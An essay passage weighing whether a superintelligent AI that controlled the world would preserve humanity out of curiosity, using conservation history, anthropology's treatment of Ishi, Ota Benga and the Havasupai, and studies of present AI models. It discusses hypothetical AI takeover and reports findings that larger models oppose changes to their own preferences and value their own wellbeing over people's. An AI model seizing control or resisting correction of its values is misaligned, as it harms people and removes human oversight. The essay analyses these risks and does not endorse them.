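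Gorillas provide a clearer comparison. Their survival depends more on whether people guard their forests every day than on how interesting scientists find them. The number of mountain gorillas had fallen below 620 in the 1980s and has since grown, while eastern lowland gorillas, which belong to the same species, have declined by about 60 per cent in 20 years, to fewer than 7,000. Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026) attributes the recovery to intensive conservation, and the decline to poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict. Senckenberg, the German research institute behind the latest assessment, reports that lowland gorilla numbers have also held steady in some well-managed forests.

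### Chimpanzees in American laboratories

In the laboratory, by contrast, people kept chimpanzees alive because they were useful for research. Chimpanzees are so similar to humans that they can catch some human diseases that other laboratory animals can't, and researchers used them to develop a vaccine against hepatitis B. In the 1980s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, paid for a breeding programme to supply AIDS research. But chimpanzees infected with HIV very rarely fell ill, so researchers learned little about the disease from them, and laboratories had hundreds of animals they did not need.

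In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. It proposed three conditions for any that continued:

1. The research had to be necessary for public health.
2. There had to be no other way to get the knowledge, whether from a different animal, a laboratory method or human volunteers.
3. The chimpanzees had to live in groups and surroundings that suited their species.

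NIH accepted the advice in 2013 and decided to retire most of its roughly 360 chimpanzees, keeping up to 50 in case research needed them. In 2015 the US Fish and Wildlife Service extended the endangered classification of wild chimpanzees to captive ones, so invasive research on them required a permit. Later that year NIH decided to retire the chimpanzees it had kept in reserve as well. Many of the animals went to Chimp Haven, a sanctuary in Louisiana, though NIH left some in laboratories because it judged them too frail to move.

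Invasive research ended partly because chimpanzees had become less useful and partly because people objected to what the research did to them. The second condition reflects both reasons, since someone indifferent to chimpanzees would ask only which method was cheapest. An AI that studied people might also find better methods, such as the emulations described earlier. But the retired chimpanzees had somewhere to go only because Congress had created a sanctuary system for them in 2000. An AI interested only in knowledge would have no reason to support people it no longer needed to study.

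### Breeding the last condors

Captive breeding saved the California condor. By 1982 only about 22 were left. Biologists trapped the last wild one in 1987, which brought the total in captivity to 27, and zoos in Los Angeles and San Diego began to breed them. Releases started in 1992. There are now more than 500 condors, most of them in the wild. Many still die from eating carcasses that contain lead from hunters' bullets.

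The programme preserved the birds better than it preserved their way of life. A young condor normally spends many months with its parents and then learns from older birds. To produce more chicks, keepers took eggs from the parents. They fed the chicks with hand puppets shaped like condor heads so that the birds would not grow attached to people. Some of the first birds they released approached people anyway, and others perched on power lines and died. Keepers then installed dummy power poles that gave a mild shock, and housed young condors with adult mentors. They had also treated the captured birds for parasites, and a species of louse known only from California condors probably died out as a result.

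Chimpanzees have even more to lose in this way. Researchers have identified more than 40 ways of using tools that chimpanzees probably learn from one another, according to Wessling and colleagues. For instance, some western chimpanzees crack nuts with stone or wooden hammers, which seems to be a local tradition rather than an instinct. Human disturbance has been eroding such traditions even where the animals survive. Conservationists have begun to treat the traditions as worth protecting in their own right, and a United Nations treaty on migratory species now has a programme for the nut-crackers. Taking infants to a zoo would save their genes, but the infants would not learn to crack nuts unless an adult there knew how.

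An AI that removed people from their societies to breed them would face the same difficulty. It could teach the children from recordings, which zoos could not do for condors, but it would do so only if it wanted the children to resemble their ancestors.

### Frozen cells

The animal equivalent of a stored record is a collection of frozen cells, and the best known is at San Diego's zoo. The Ukrainian television report *Навіщо людство вбиває тварин, а потім знову їх створює* ("Why humanity kills animals and then recreates them", 2+2, 2026) describes it as a 25-square-metre room containing sperm, eggs and embryos from more than a thousand species, frozen in liquid nitrogen. A biologist in the report thinks people will one day be able to bring back any species from ordinary body cells.

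That has partly come true. In 2020 scientists used cells that the San Diego collection had held since 1988 to clone a black-footed ferret, a North American species that was once down to a handful of animals. The clone carried genes that the living population had lost. But a domestic ferret had to give birth to her, and she could join an existing breeding programme whose staff knew how to raise her species.

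The collection also holds cells of the po'ouli, a small Hawaiian bird. The last known po'ouli died in 2004, and nobody has produced a living bird from the cells. Even if someone did, it would have no adults of its species to learn from. The northern white rhinoceros still had two living females when its last male died in 2018, and scientists have been trying to produce calves using frozen sperm and surrogate mothers from a related subspecies.

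Freezing cells takes little space and money, and it keeps open the option of bringing a species back later, which Turchin and others want an AI to do for humans. But so far no one has brought back the po'ouli. If an AI stored human genomes and then lost interest, people would be in the same position.

### Why people protect animals

Scientific interest was seldom the only motive for protecting these animals, and it often helped protect them by encouraging other motives. Goodall gave the chimpanzees at Gombe names instead of numbers and wrote about their characters, and her readers became fond of them. This affection made it easier to pass laws and raise money. Her research probably did more for chimpanzees by making people care about them than by making them useful to science. An AI might learn as much about people as Goodall learned about chimpanzees without becoming fond of its subjects.

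Tourism has been especially important for mountain gorillas. Rwanda doubled the price of an hour with them to $1,500 in 2017, so a living gorilla is worth far more to the country than the land it occupies. Uganda earns money from chimpanzees too. IBTimes Singapore's *Bwindi Impenetrable National Park Conducts Its First Ever Chimpanzee Census* (2026) reports a count of 426 in a park famous for its gorillas, and some people see an opportunity to start chimpanzee tours there. Some conservationists oppose this because they expect more visitors to increase conflict between people and wildlife. For humanity, the nearest equivalent to these tourists would be the alien buyers discussed earlier, who may not exist.

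### Where the comparison breaks down

The record of conservation shows that being interesting to a more powerful species does not keep animals safe. Many people have been fascinated by chimpanzees for decades, yet in that time chimpanzees have lost much of their habitat and some have spent their lives in laboratories. This record can't show how an AI would treat people, because an AI might not share the motives that led humans to protect animals or to harm them.

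The comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because the scientists who value chimpanzees don't control the forests. They have to compete with farmers, miners, poachers and governments that have other priorities. A single superintelligence would control both the research and the land. If it wanted to keep people, no competing group could prevent it, and by the estimates in the previous section it could leave them the whole Earth using only a tiny share of its resources. If there were several AIs, the situation would be more like West Africa's, where one group's wish to protect an animal does not stop another from clearing its habitat.

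Another difference, speed, makes the comparison too optimistic. Farmers have taken thousands of years to spread across Africa, which gave people time to notice that chimpanzees were disappearing and to create parks. Chimpanzees also still live on much land that people have no use for yet. An AI that covered the planet with factories in a few years would leave no such land, so the only people to survive would be those it had decided to keep. It might not need many for research alone. Gombe's 77 chimpanzees are too few to be safe from extinction, but scientists are still learning from them.

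## What happened when people catalogued other peoples

Powerful societies have also studied other human beings, and have sometimes valued them for being the last or rarest of their kind. When Musk argued in 2023 that a curious AI would spare humanity, a letter to the Guardian responded by citing the institutions that human curiosity has created. American examples include a museum that housed a living man among its collections and a zoo that put another man in its monkey house. Unlike chimpanzees, these men could object to their treatment, and other people could object on their behalf.

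### Ishi at the University of California

From the late nineteenth century, anthropologists hurried to record the languages, songs and crafts of peoples they expected to die out, an effort known as salvage anthropology. The anthropologists usually arrived after settlers had taken the land.

The Yahi of northern California numbered about 400 before the gold rush of 1849. Bower reports in *Ishi's Long Road Home* that white vigilantes and bounty hunters massacred most of them after it began, and that a band of 5 to 20 survivors hid in the woods from 1870. In August 1911 a starving man, apparently the last of the Yahi, walked into the town of Oroville. The sheriff handed him over to Thomas Waterman, an anthropologist at the University of California, who took him to live in the university's museum in San Francisco. Yahi custom discouraged people from telling strangers their names, so Alfred Kroeber,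 the head of the anthropology department, called him Ishi, from the Yahi word for "man".

Ishi made arrows and lit fires in front of visitors, 24,000 of whom came in the first six months. He spoke, sang and told stories for more than five hours of wax-cylinder recordings, and worked on the Yahi language with the linguist Edward Sapir. He was also the museum's assistant janitor, and practised archery with his doctor, the surgeon Saxton Pope. He had little resistance to the city's diseases, and died of tuberculosis in March 1916.

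Kroeber was away at the time. When he learned that Pope was planning an autopsy, he wrote to ask a colleague to stop it. If anyone mentioned the interests of science, the colleague should reply that "science can go to hell", because they would stand by their friends. Synapse's *Ishi* (2014) reports that the letter arrived too late. Pope had kept the brain, and seven months after Ishi's death Kroeber himself offered it to Aleš Hrdlička, a Smithsonian curator who was studying links between brain size and race. Hrdlička accepted the brain but never published any measurements.

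Nobody knows why Kroeber changed his mind. Nancy Rockafellar and Orin Starn, who helped to trace the brain in the 1990s, thought that Kroeber and his colleagues had been fond of Ishi but had also seen him as an object of study. George Foster, a former student of Kroeber's, defended Kroeber, arguing that Ishi had comfortable rooms, lived longer than he would have on a reservation, and was probably pleased to record his language. James Hayward of the Redding Rancheria, a tribe that includes descendants of the Yahi's relatives, said in Indian Country Today's *Still Exploiting Him* that Kroeber had used Ishi to advance his career, though Hayward also thought there had been few alternatives. Theodora Kroeber's biography of Ishi says that he chose to stay at the museum when a government agent offered to move him, though he could not have chosen to go back to his own people, because they were dead.

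That also left no Yahi to claim what the scientists had kept. Maidu people from the same part of California began searching for the brain in 1997, and in January 1999 the Smithsonian confirmed that it was in storage in Maryland. The museum refused to give it to the Maidu because it thought other tribes were more closely related to Ishi. Starn told BackStory's *Segment from Let’s Make Up* that press coverage had embarrassed the Smithsonian into moving quickly. A 1989 law already required the museum to return Native American remains to their relatives. The Redding Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe buried the brain with Ishi's ashes in 2000, 84 years after his death.

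Ishi was a poor representative of an untouched culture. He had grown up in hiding, with few elders to teach him. He liked to make arrowheads out of bottle glass, and they were shaped more like those of the neighbouring Wintu than those of his own people, the Yahi. He also refused to discuss his family and never told anyone his real name. People could not keep such things private from an AI that could read memories from a brain scan, which nobody can do today.

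### Ota Benga at the Bronx Zoo

Ota Benga was a Mbuti man from the Congo. Samuel Verner, an American businessman, bought him from slave traders in 1904 and exhibited him at the World's Fair in St Louis. Two years later, Verner left him at the Bronx Zoo in New York. The director, William Hornaday, first had him help with the animals and then put him on display in the monkey house with an orangutan. *The man who was caged in a zoo* (Newkirk, 2015) describes crowds of up to 500 people at a time around the cage, and American Heritage reports that 40,000 people came on a single afternoon.

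The zoo recorded almost nothing about Benga except the age, height, weight and place of origin on its sign. Hornaday wanted a spectacle, and Madison Grant, the secretary of the society that ran the zoo, supported him. Grant later wrote a book claiming that Nordic peoples were superior, which Hitler is said to have called his bible (Jacobs, 2020, *Racist incident from Bronx Zoo's past draws apology*). The display encouraged visitors to see an African as something between a person and an ape, and their curiosity made it profitable to continue.

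Black ministers in the city protested at once. One, James Gordon, said that his race was depressed enough "without exhibiting one of us with the apes". Hornaday told the mayor that the ministers only wanted publicity, but the display ended within days. Cristián Samper, the head of the organisation that now runs the zoo, later apologised for the display and credited the ministers with ending it (Samper, 2020). Benga moved to an orphanage that Gordon directed, and later worked in a tobacco factory in Virginia. He hoped to go home, but the First World War stopped the passenger ships, and he killed himself in March 1916.

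Benga had no control over the records of what happened to him. Researchers could read the zoo's letters in its archive, but the letters were not online until the Wildlife Conservation Society published them in *Understanding Our History* (2020). The American Museum of Natural History kept a cast of his body and labelled it "Pygmy", without his name.

### The Human Genome Diversity Project

In 1991 the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and several colleagues proposed collecting DNA from isolated peoples around the world before those peoples merged with their neighbours. They called this a "vanishing opportunity", with much the same urgency as salvage anthropologists. Their proposal became the Human Genome Diversity Project. Indigenous organisations objected that scientists were finding money to preserve Indigenous people's cells while their communities struggled to survive. They also feared that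 companies would patent their genes, and some called the effort the "Vampire Project".

The project never went ahead on the scale its founders had planned. A smaller collection with a similar name opened in Paris in 2002. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* (Fullerton and Lee, 2011) describes it as a set of cell lines, which scientists can keep growing in a laboratory, from 1,050 people in 51 populations. Different researchers had taken most of the samples earlier for their own purposes. The collection records only each donor's sex, population and location, not their name. Scientists could obtain DNA by emailing their agreement to its terms, without any formal review of what they meant to study.

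Fullerton and Lee found 148 papers published between 2002 and 2009 that used the collection. Most studied human variation and ancestry, as the collection's founders had intended. A few reached conclusions that could stigmatise whole populations. One reported that a new variant of a gene linked to brain size had spread rapidly in the past 5,800 years, which some people took to mean that brains had evolved faster outside Africa. Removing the donors' names did not prevent this kind of harm, because each sample was still labelled with the name of a people. Fullerton and Lee accept that it takes judgement to decide which findings are objectionable. But the donors had no part in that judgement, and an AI with everyone's genome on file would have even less need to consult them.

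### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

The Havasupai, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, asked scientists to study why so many of them had diabetes. In 1989 a member of the tribe approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), Martin recruited the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the tribe would probably not be interested, but she applied almost immediately for a grant to study it. At that stage of the case, the court had to view the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe. Markow denied any wrongdoing.

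Researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people between 1990 and 1992. The donors believed they were contributing to diabetes research, but *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* quotes the consent form as mentioning "behavioral/medical disorders", a phrase broad enough to include schizophrenia. The researchers soon decided that diabetes was increasing too fast among the Havasupai for genes to explain it. They and others kept using the blood, for at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of these were about schizophrenia and inbreeding, and others were about ancient migrations from Asia, which conflicted with the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon. The tribe's claim to be the canyon's guardians rests on that belief, according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*.

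The Havasupai found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a student's dissertation defence and asked how he had obtained permission. Martin told the tribal council a few days later that the university might have mishandled the samples. The tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation and sued the following year. Lawyers for the tribe's members wrote that many members had become afraid to go to the health clinic.

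A trial judge dismissed the case because the tribe had not explained how it arrived at its $50 million demand, but the appeal court reversed the dismissal in 2008. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000, or about $17,000 for each of the 41 plaintiffs. It also agreed to return the remaining blood and to help with scholarships and a clinic. Because the parties settled, the case set no legal precedent (Embryo Project Encyclopedia).

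The researchers started with a question the tribe wanted answered, then found other questions they could answer with the same blood samples. An AI might likewise start by studying a disease on people's behalf, then keep their samples for research they would never have agreed to.

### Leaving people alone

Some governments now protect isolated peoples by keeping outsiders, including scientists, away from them. The best-known case is North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands. The Sentinelese have usually met visitors with arrows, and they have reason to be wary. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off an elderly couple and four children to study them. All six fell ill, the couple died, and Portman sent the children back with presents.

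Indian anthropologists began bringing gifts to North Sentinel Island in the 1960s, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from their hands. But India ended the visits a few years later, and the law forbids anyone to land. Officials check on the islanders from boats and aircraft. No outsider knows their language, or whether there are fifty of them or several times as many.

Brazil used to send expeditions to win over isolated groups with metal tools. Measles, influenza and other infections then killed many of them. The Panará numbered several hundred when officials made contact in 1973, and only 79 two years later. In 1987 the government's agency for Indigenous peoples adopted a rule against making contact unless a group was in danger or sought contact itself. The agency has confirmed the existence of nearly thirty isolated groups, and tries to keep loggers, miners and missionaries off their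 land.

These policies protect people's health and their freedom to live as they choose, but they also withhold a lot, including medicine. A child with pneumonia on North Sentinel gets no antibiotics, and the islanders can't decide whether they want antibiotics because they have never heard of them. Officials could explain antibiotics only by making contact, which might start an epidemic. In effect, the Indian government has made the decision for the islanders, though they have shot arrows at outsiders, which suggests they want to be left alone.

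The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that such small groups are unlikely to survive in isolation, and that many hide from fear rather than preference. They recommended carefully planned contact, with doctors present. Indigenous rights organisations replied that contact has usually been a disaster and that governments seldom provide the doctors for long enough. What happened to a group that came out of the forest in Acre, Brazil, in 2014 supports part of each argument. Its members said outsiders had attacked them, and they wanted help. They caught influenza almost immediately, and a medical team treated them in time.

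A man in the Brazilian state of Rondônia was in a position much like Ishi's. Ranchers and miners had killed the rest of his people, and he lived alone for about 26 years. Officials watched from a distance, left him tools and seeds, and kept others off his land. When they found him dead in his hammock in 2022, nobody had learned his name or a word of his language. Scholars lost much that the museum in San Francisco would have recorded, but he had made it clear that he wanted to be left alone.

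Governments adopted no-contact policies because contact endangered isolated peoples, even though this meant giving up the chance to learn from them. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* instead treats these policies as a way of preserving complexity. Governments don't always keep the policies when the land becomes valuable. In 2022 India approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, where most of the Shompen people avoid outsiders.

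An AI would have a weaker excuse than India for withholding medicine, because it could presumably treat people without infecting them, and could explain in their own language what it was offering. If it stayed silent to avoid spoiling its data, the people it watched might die of diseases it knew how to cure, without knowing there was anyone they could ask for help.

### Records that later helped

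Some anthropologists' records have become very useful to descendants of the people they describe. In 1929 John Peabody Harrington, a linguist at the Smithsonian, wrote down what he could of Mutsun, a Californian language, from its last fluent speaker, Ascensión Solórsano, shortly before she died. Decades later, Quirina Luna and other Mutsun people began to relearn the language from his notes, and she and two linguists published a dictionary in 2016. Since the 1990s, the University of California at Berkeley has run workshops in which Native Californians use its old recordings and field notes to relearn their languages. In Massachusetts, Jessie Little Doe Baird revived Wampanoag from a seventeenth-century Bible, deeds and letters, and her daughter became its first native speaker in more than a century.

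These archives could help because the peoples they described had survived and could access them. No Yahi community remains to relearn Yahi from Ishi's wax cylinders. If an AI kept only a record of humanity, nobody would be left to use it this way unless the AI created new people.

Researchers have also proposed ways to give communities more say over existing records. Fullerton and Lee suggest that representatives of the donors should vote on who may use a collection, or that its managers should tell donors how scientists are using their data and let them withdraw. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and advocates, published a broader set of standards called the CARE principles:

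- **Collective benefit:** the community as a whole should gain from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control:** the community should decide how others collect, keep and use the data.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should be able to show how this supports the community.
- **Ethics:** the community's rights and welfare should come first at every stage, including any later use.

The principles respond to the open science movement, which had focused mostly on making data easy to find and reuse. Under them, the Havasupai council would have decided whether anyone could use the tribe's blood to study schizophrenia. But the principles are not laws, and they work only if whoever holds the data agrees to follow them or can be made to. An AI might consult people about their records, but they would have authority over those records only as long as the AI allowed it.

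### What protected the people studied

Curiosity produced most of the knowledge in these cases but did very little to protect the people being studied. Ishi is a partial exception, since the anthropologists who wanted to study him also gave him a home. In the other cases, people were safer when someone restrained those who wanted to study them, and there might be nobody who could restrain an AI.

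The Havasupai could sue because the university had to obey the same courts as everyone else in Arizona. People in a reserve might have their own courts, but those courts would have no power over the AI. Protest worked against the Bronx Zoo and the Smithsonian because both institutions cared about their reputations. A superintelligence that already had control would not depend on public opinion for money or votes. Its subjects could refuse to cooperate, as Ishi did when he kept quiet about his family, but that would matter only if the AI could not get the same information by watching or scanning them.

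The ministers who defended Benga had no legal claim to him and had never met him, but they recognised him as one of their own and expected other people to see that he was human too. Kroeber was loyal to Ishi because he had eaten, worked and travelled with him. An AI might develop some equivalent of these bonds, but it would not be the same species as its subjects and would have no experience of being weak or on display.

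Hornaday and Grant used Benga to illustrate their belief in a hierarchy of races, whereas a future AI would have no obvious need to humiliate the people it studied. But human institutions had time to change. When the Bronx Zoo apologised, 114 years after it exhibited Benga, everyone responsible was dead and their successors thought differently. A single AI that kept the same goals would have no successors to reconsider and apologise for its treatment of people.

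## Experiments with present AI systems

No AI has been able to decide whether humanity survives, so nobody can observe the preservation scenario directly. But researchers can test parts of it on today's language models, AIs that learn from large amounts of text. They have measured how well these models substitute for real people, which outcomes the models prefer, and how AI suggestions change what people write. Other researchers have built simple agents whose only reward is curiosity and observed their behavior.

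### Centaur

An AI would have less need for living people if a model could predict what they would do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most ambitious attempts to build such a model. Its model, Centaur, is the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines to find out which pays more. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far.

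Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants they had left out of its training. They scored it by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the choice the person made. A lower score is better, and e^(−score) is the typical probability Centaur gave to people's choices.

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
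| Psychologists' models of particular tasks | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted people's behavior better than the psychologists' models did in all but one experiment. It also predicted behavior better than Llama did in kinds of tasks that Centaur hadn't been trained on, such as logical reasoning.

A model that predicts people's choices well may still not behave like a person when it acts on its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice. Suppose a different slot machine becomes the better one halfway through a game, and the player notices and switches. The rule is wrong only when the player switches, because each prediction is based on the player's actual last choice. If the rule were used to play the game, it would never switch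 machines.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game by feeding its own choices back to it. In some runs it never switched to the better machine, and in others it seemed to choose at random. They compared its play with a simple learning formula, not with human players. But Centaur did differ from people in two other tasks. It made far more errors than people do in a card-sorting test that it had not trained on. In a slot-machine game where people explore more when they have more turns left, Centaur did not reproduce this pattern.

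Binz and colleagues had used the same slot-machine game and got a more favourable result. Centaur's average score was 54.1, against 52.8 for people, and it explored about as much as they did. Both results can be right because the two teams measured different things. A simulated population can match people's averages without reproducing the behaviour the experiment was designed to reveal.

Neuroscience News reports a simpler test in which researchers told Centaur to "Choose Option A". They found that Centaur did not process the instruction and seemed to rely instead on statistical patterns in the experiments. Centaur's creators had not replied to questions about this when Live Science published its report. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling thought, and that the same method would fit almost any data with regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with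 LAPITHS* (2026) is also sceptical that matching people's choices shows that a model shares their mental processes. For an AI that needed only forecasts, whether the processes matched might not matter as long as conditions stayed the same.

### Agents built from interviews

Centaur predicts what a participant in an experiment will do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate particular people. They recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money. The researchers then gave a language model each person's transcript and told it to answer questions as that person would.

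The first version of the study, in 2024, reported that the agents matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the people themselves did when asked again two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method gave the same answer as the person.

| Method | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
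| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given only demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographic facts, the model did hardly better than if it had given everyone the most common answer. With the interview and the other survey answers, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the consistency of people's own answers. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. An AI could apparently learn a good deal about people's opinions from a short conversation with each of them.

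The agents were much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed agents were wrong by 0.29 on average, while assuming that everyone made the average choice gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the task two weeks later. The agents tended to choose whatever earned the most, while real people were less calculating. Two hours of talk about someone's life did not enable the agents to predict how that person would treat a stranger when money was at stake. An AI that kept only recordings of what people said would have the same gap.

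Interviews also take time to collect. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses interviews that are already public, and notes that researchers still lack the data and tests to simulate real individuals at scale.

### Flattened differences

A population of copies can be too uniform even if each copy is fairly accurate. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts, the standard deviation of its answers was 70 per cent of that of real answers. Interviews and surveys raised this to 87 per cent.

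The reduced spread matters most for people with unusual views. Suppose opinions on some question follow a bell curve, and count anyone more than two standard deviations from the average as unusual. A real population of 10,000 would contain about 455 unusual people. By the same cutoff, a simulated population with 87 per cent of the spread would contain about 215, and one with 70 per cent would contain about 43, less than a tenth of the real number.

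The simulated people were also too consistent. The average correlation between their attitudes and their political ideology was 0.57 when the model had only demographic facts and 0.38 when it had the fuller information, compared with 0.26 among the real participants. The simulation had fewer people who vote for a party but disagree with it about religion or schools. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a related failure with the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, where neither describing a person to the model nor training it on survey data reproduced the relationships between people's answers.

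*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an extreme case. It compared people with "digital twins", models that imitate them using detailed personal data. On one question, where the textbook answer was to combine the available information, 99.8 per cent of the twins gave that answer, compared with 71.5 per cent of the people.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) summarises two larger projects. One comprised 19 studies of digital twins, in which the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The other compared language models with 67,201 people from 74 countries. The models recovered most of the differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

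An AI that wanted to preserve human variety would therefore lose much of it by replacing people with simulations like these. This gives it a reason to keep people alive, but that reason may not last. Park and colleagues further reduced most of the distortions by training a smaller model on other participants' interviews and answers. All of these simulations rely on what people said or chose, whereas a superintelligence might have scans of their brains.

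### Agents rewarded for curiosity

Schmidhuber's theory rewards an agent for improving its predictions. Many experiments have used a cruder reward that is easier to calculate, the size of the agent's mistake:

reward = (what happened − what the agent predicted)²

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* without receiving any points. The agent tried to predict what it would see after each move and was rewarded for its errors, so it kept looking for places it couldn't yet predict. It learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level. The researchers made it ignore anything that its own actions neither affected nor depended on, so that it wouldn't stare at meaningless movement, such as leaves in the wind.

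Yuri Burda and colleagues tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 games and simulated environments for their 2018 paper, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The agents often learned to play well without access to the score, because losing a life sent them back to the familiar start of the game. When two of these agents played the table-tennis game *Pong* against each other with no reward for winning, they learned to keep the ball in play for as long as possible.

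Burda and colleagues also put an agent in a maze with a television and let it change the channel. Each change brought up a random picture that the agent could never predict. The television drastically slowed the agent's exploration of the maze, because the agent could earn rewards by changing the channel. Pathak's filter doesn't solve this "noisy TV" problem, because the agent's own actions change the picture.

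An agent of this kind can get more reward from watching a coin than from watching a person. Suppose it watches a fair coin that lands heads (1) or tails (0). Its best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error, and therefore its reward, is 0.25 on every toss, however long it watches. It also watches a villager who goes to market on nine mornings out of ten. It predicts 0.9 and receives 0.01 when she goes and 0.81 when she doesn't, an average of 0.09. The coin is almost three times as rewarding. The agent could get more reward from the villager by making her behave unpredictably, for instance by moving the market at random, but a second coin would give it just as much.

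Later in 2018, Burda and other colleagues found a partial remedy, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. They gave the agent a fixed puzzle about each scene, whose answer depended only on that scene. The agent got better at the puzzle as scenes became familiar, so its reward measured how new a scene was rather than how unpredictable the next one would be. This agent beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game most earlier AIs had played badly. Once it had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull that could kill it. Dangerous situations were harder to reach and stay in, so they remained relatively new to the agent.

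Researchers have since used curiosity rewards to train language models, mostly as a way to improve other abilities. In *CDE* (2025), Runpeng Dai and colleagues gave a model a bonus for answers that it had rated as unlikely or whose estimated value was uncertain. The bonus encouraged more varied approaches to mathematical problems and raised the model's score on a competition exam by about three points.

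Yanming Wan and colleagues came closer to rewarding an AI for studying people in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025). Their model earned a reward when talking with a simulated user made its guesses about that user more accurate. It learned to ask about users' traits and to adapt its teaching or advice to them. Once it knew what kind of user it was talking to, it had little more reward to gain from learning. The developers wanted the model to learn about users so that it could help them, but the curiosity reward alone would not have made it help.

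### What language models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for consistent preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. For most experiments they asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward one letter.

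They then gave every outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The scores had to fit this formula as well as possible:

P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

The function Φ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time, and a wider gap makes the choice more certain.

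A model's preferences can be scored on a single scale only if they aren't circular. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot should not prefer a parrot to a kayak. Random answers would make a quarter of such triples circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent were. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

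Two of the results bear on how an AI might treat people it controlled. Larger models generally disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, and a superintelligence that shared this dislike might never build a reserve by conquest. Larger models were also more opposed than smaller ones to futures in which their own preferences changed. If a superintelligence had only this second tendency, the people in a reserve would find it hard to persuade it to treat them differently.

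The best-known result is about the value of lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these exchange rates, they fitted a curve to the model's scores for different numbers of lives:

score for N lives = a × ln N + b

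The exchange rate can make a weak preference look strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.1 for both countries and that b is 0.23 higher for Japan. Ten American lives then score the same as one Japanese life, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. But if every outcome's score has a variance of 1, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 56 per cent of the time. The exchange rate is ten to one because the number of deaths has very little effect on this imaginary model's scores.

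To check whether the scores were stable, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, changed the labels and put the questions inside long programming tasks. The scores of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same. Models sometimes chose the same letter regardless of the order of the options. In these cases, GPT-4o favoured "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". The researchers interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, since averaging over both orders made the scores fit better.

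Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found less stability when they tested models' cultural values in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). The results changed considerably with the format of the questions. Forced choices are especially weak when the subject is human life, because the model can't answer that two lives matter equally. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model may deny preferring one nationality when asked directly. They take the pattern of forced choices as better evidence of its values, but the pattern could also be a product of the method.

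Neither study tested whether models prefer that humanity remain varied and free. Mazeika and colleagues print 20 of their 500 outcomes as examples, including the discovery of a new species in the Amazon, but none of the 20 is about the survival of human cultures or people's right to govern themselves. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* called for tests of whether AI models prefer complexity, but no published experiment appears to have tested this for human societies.

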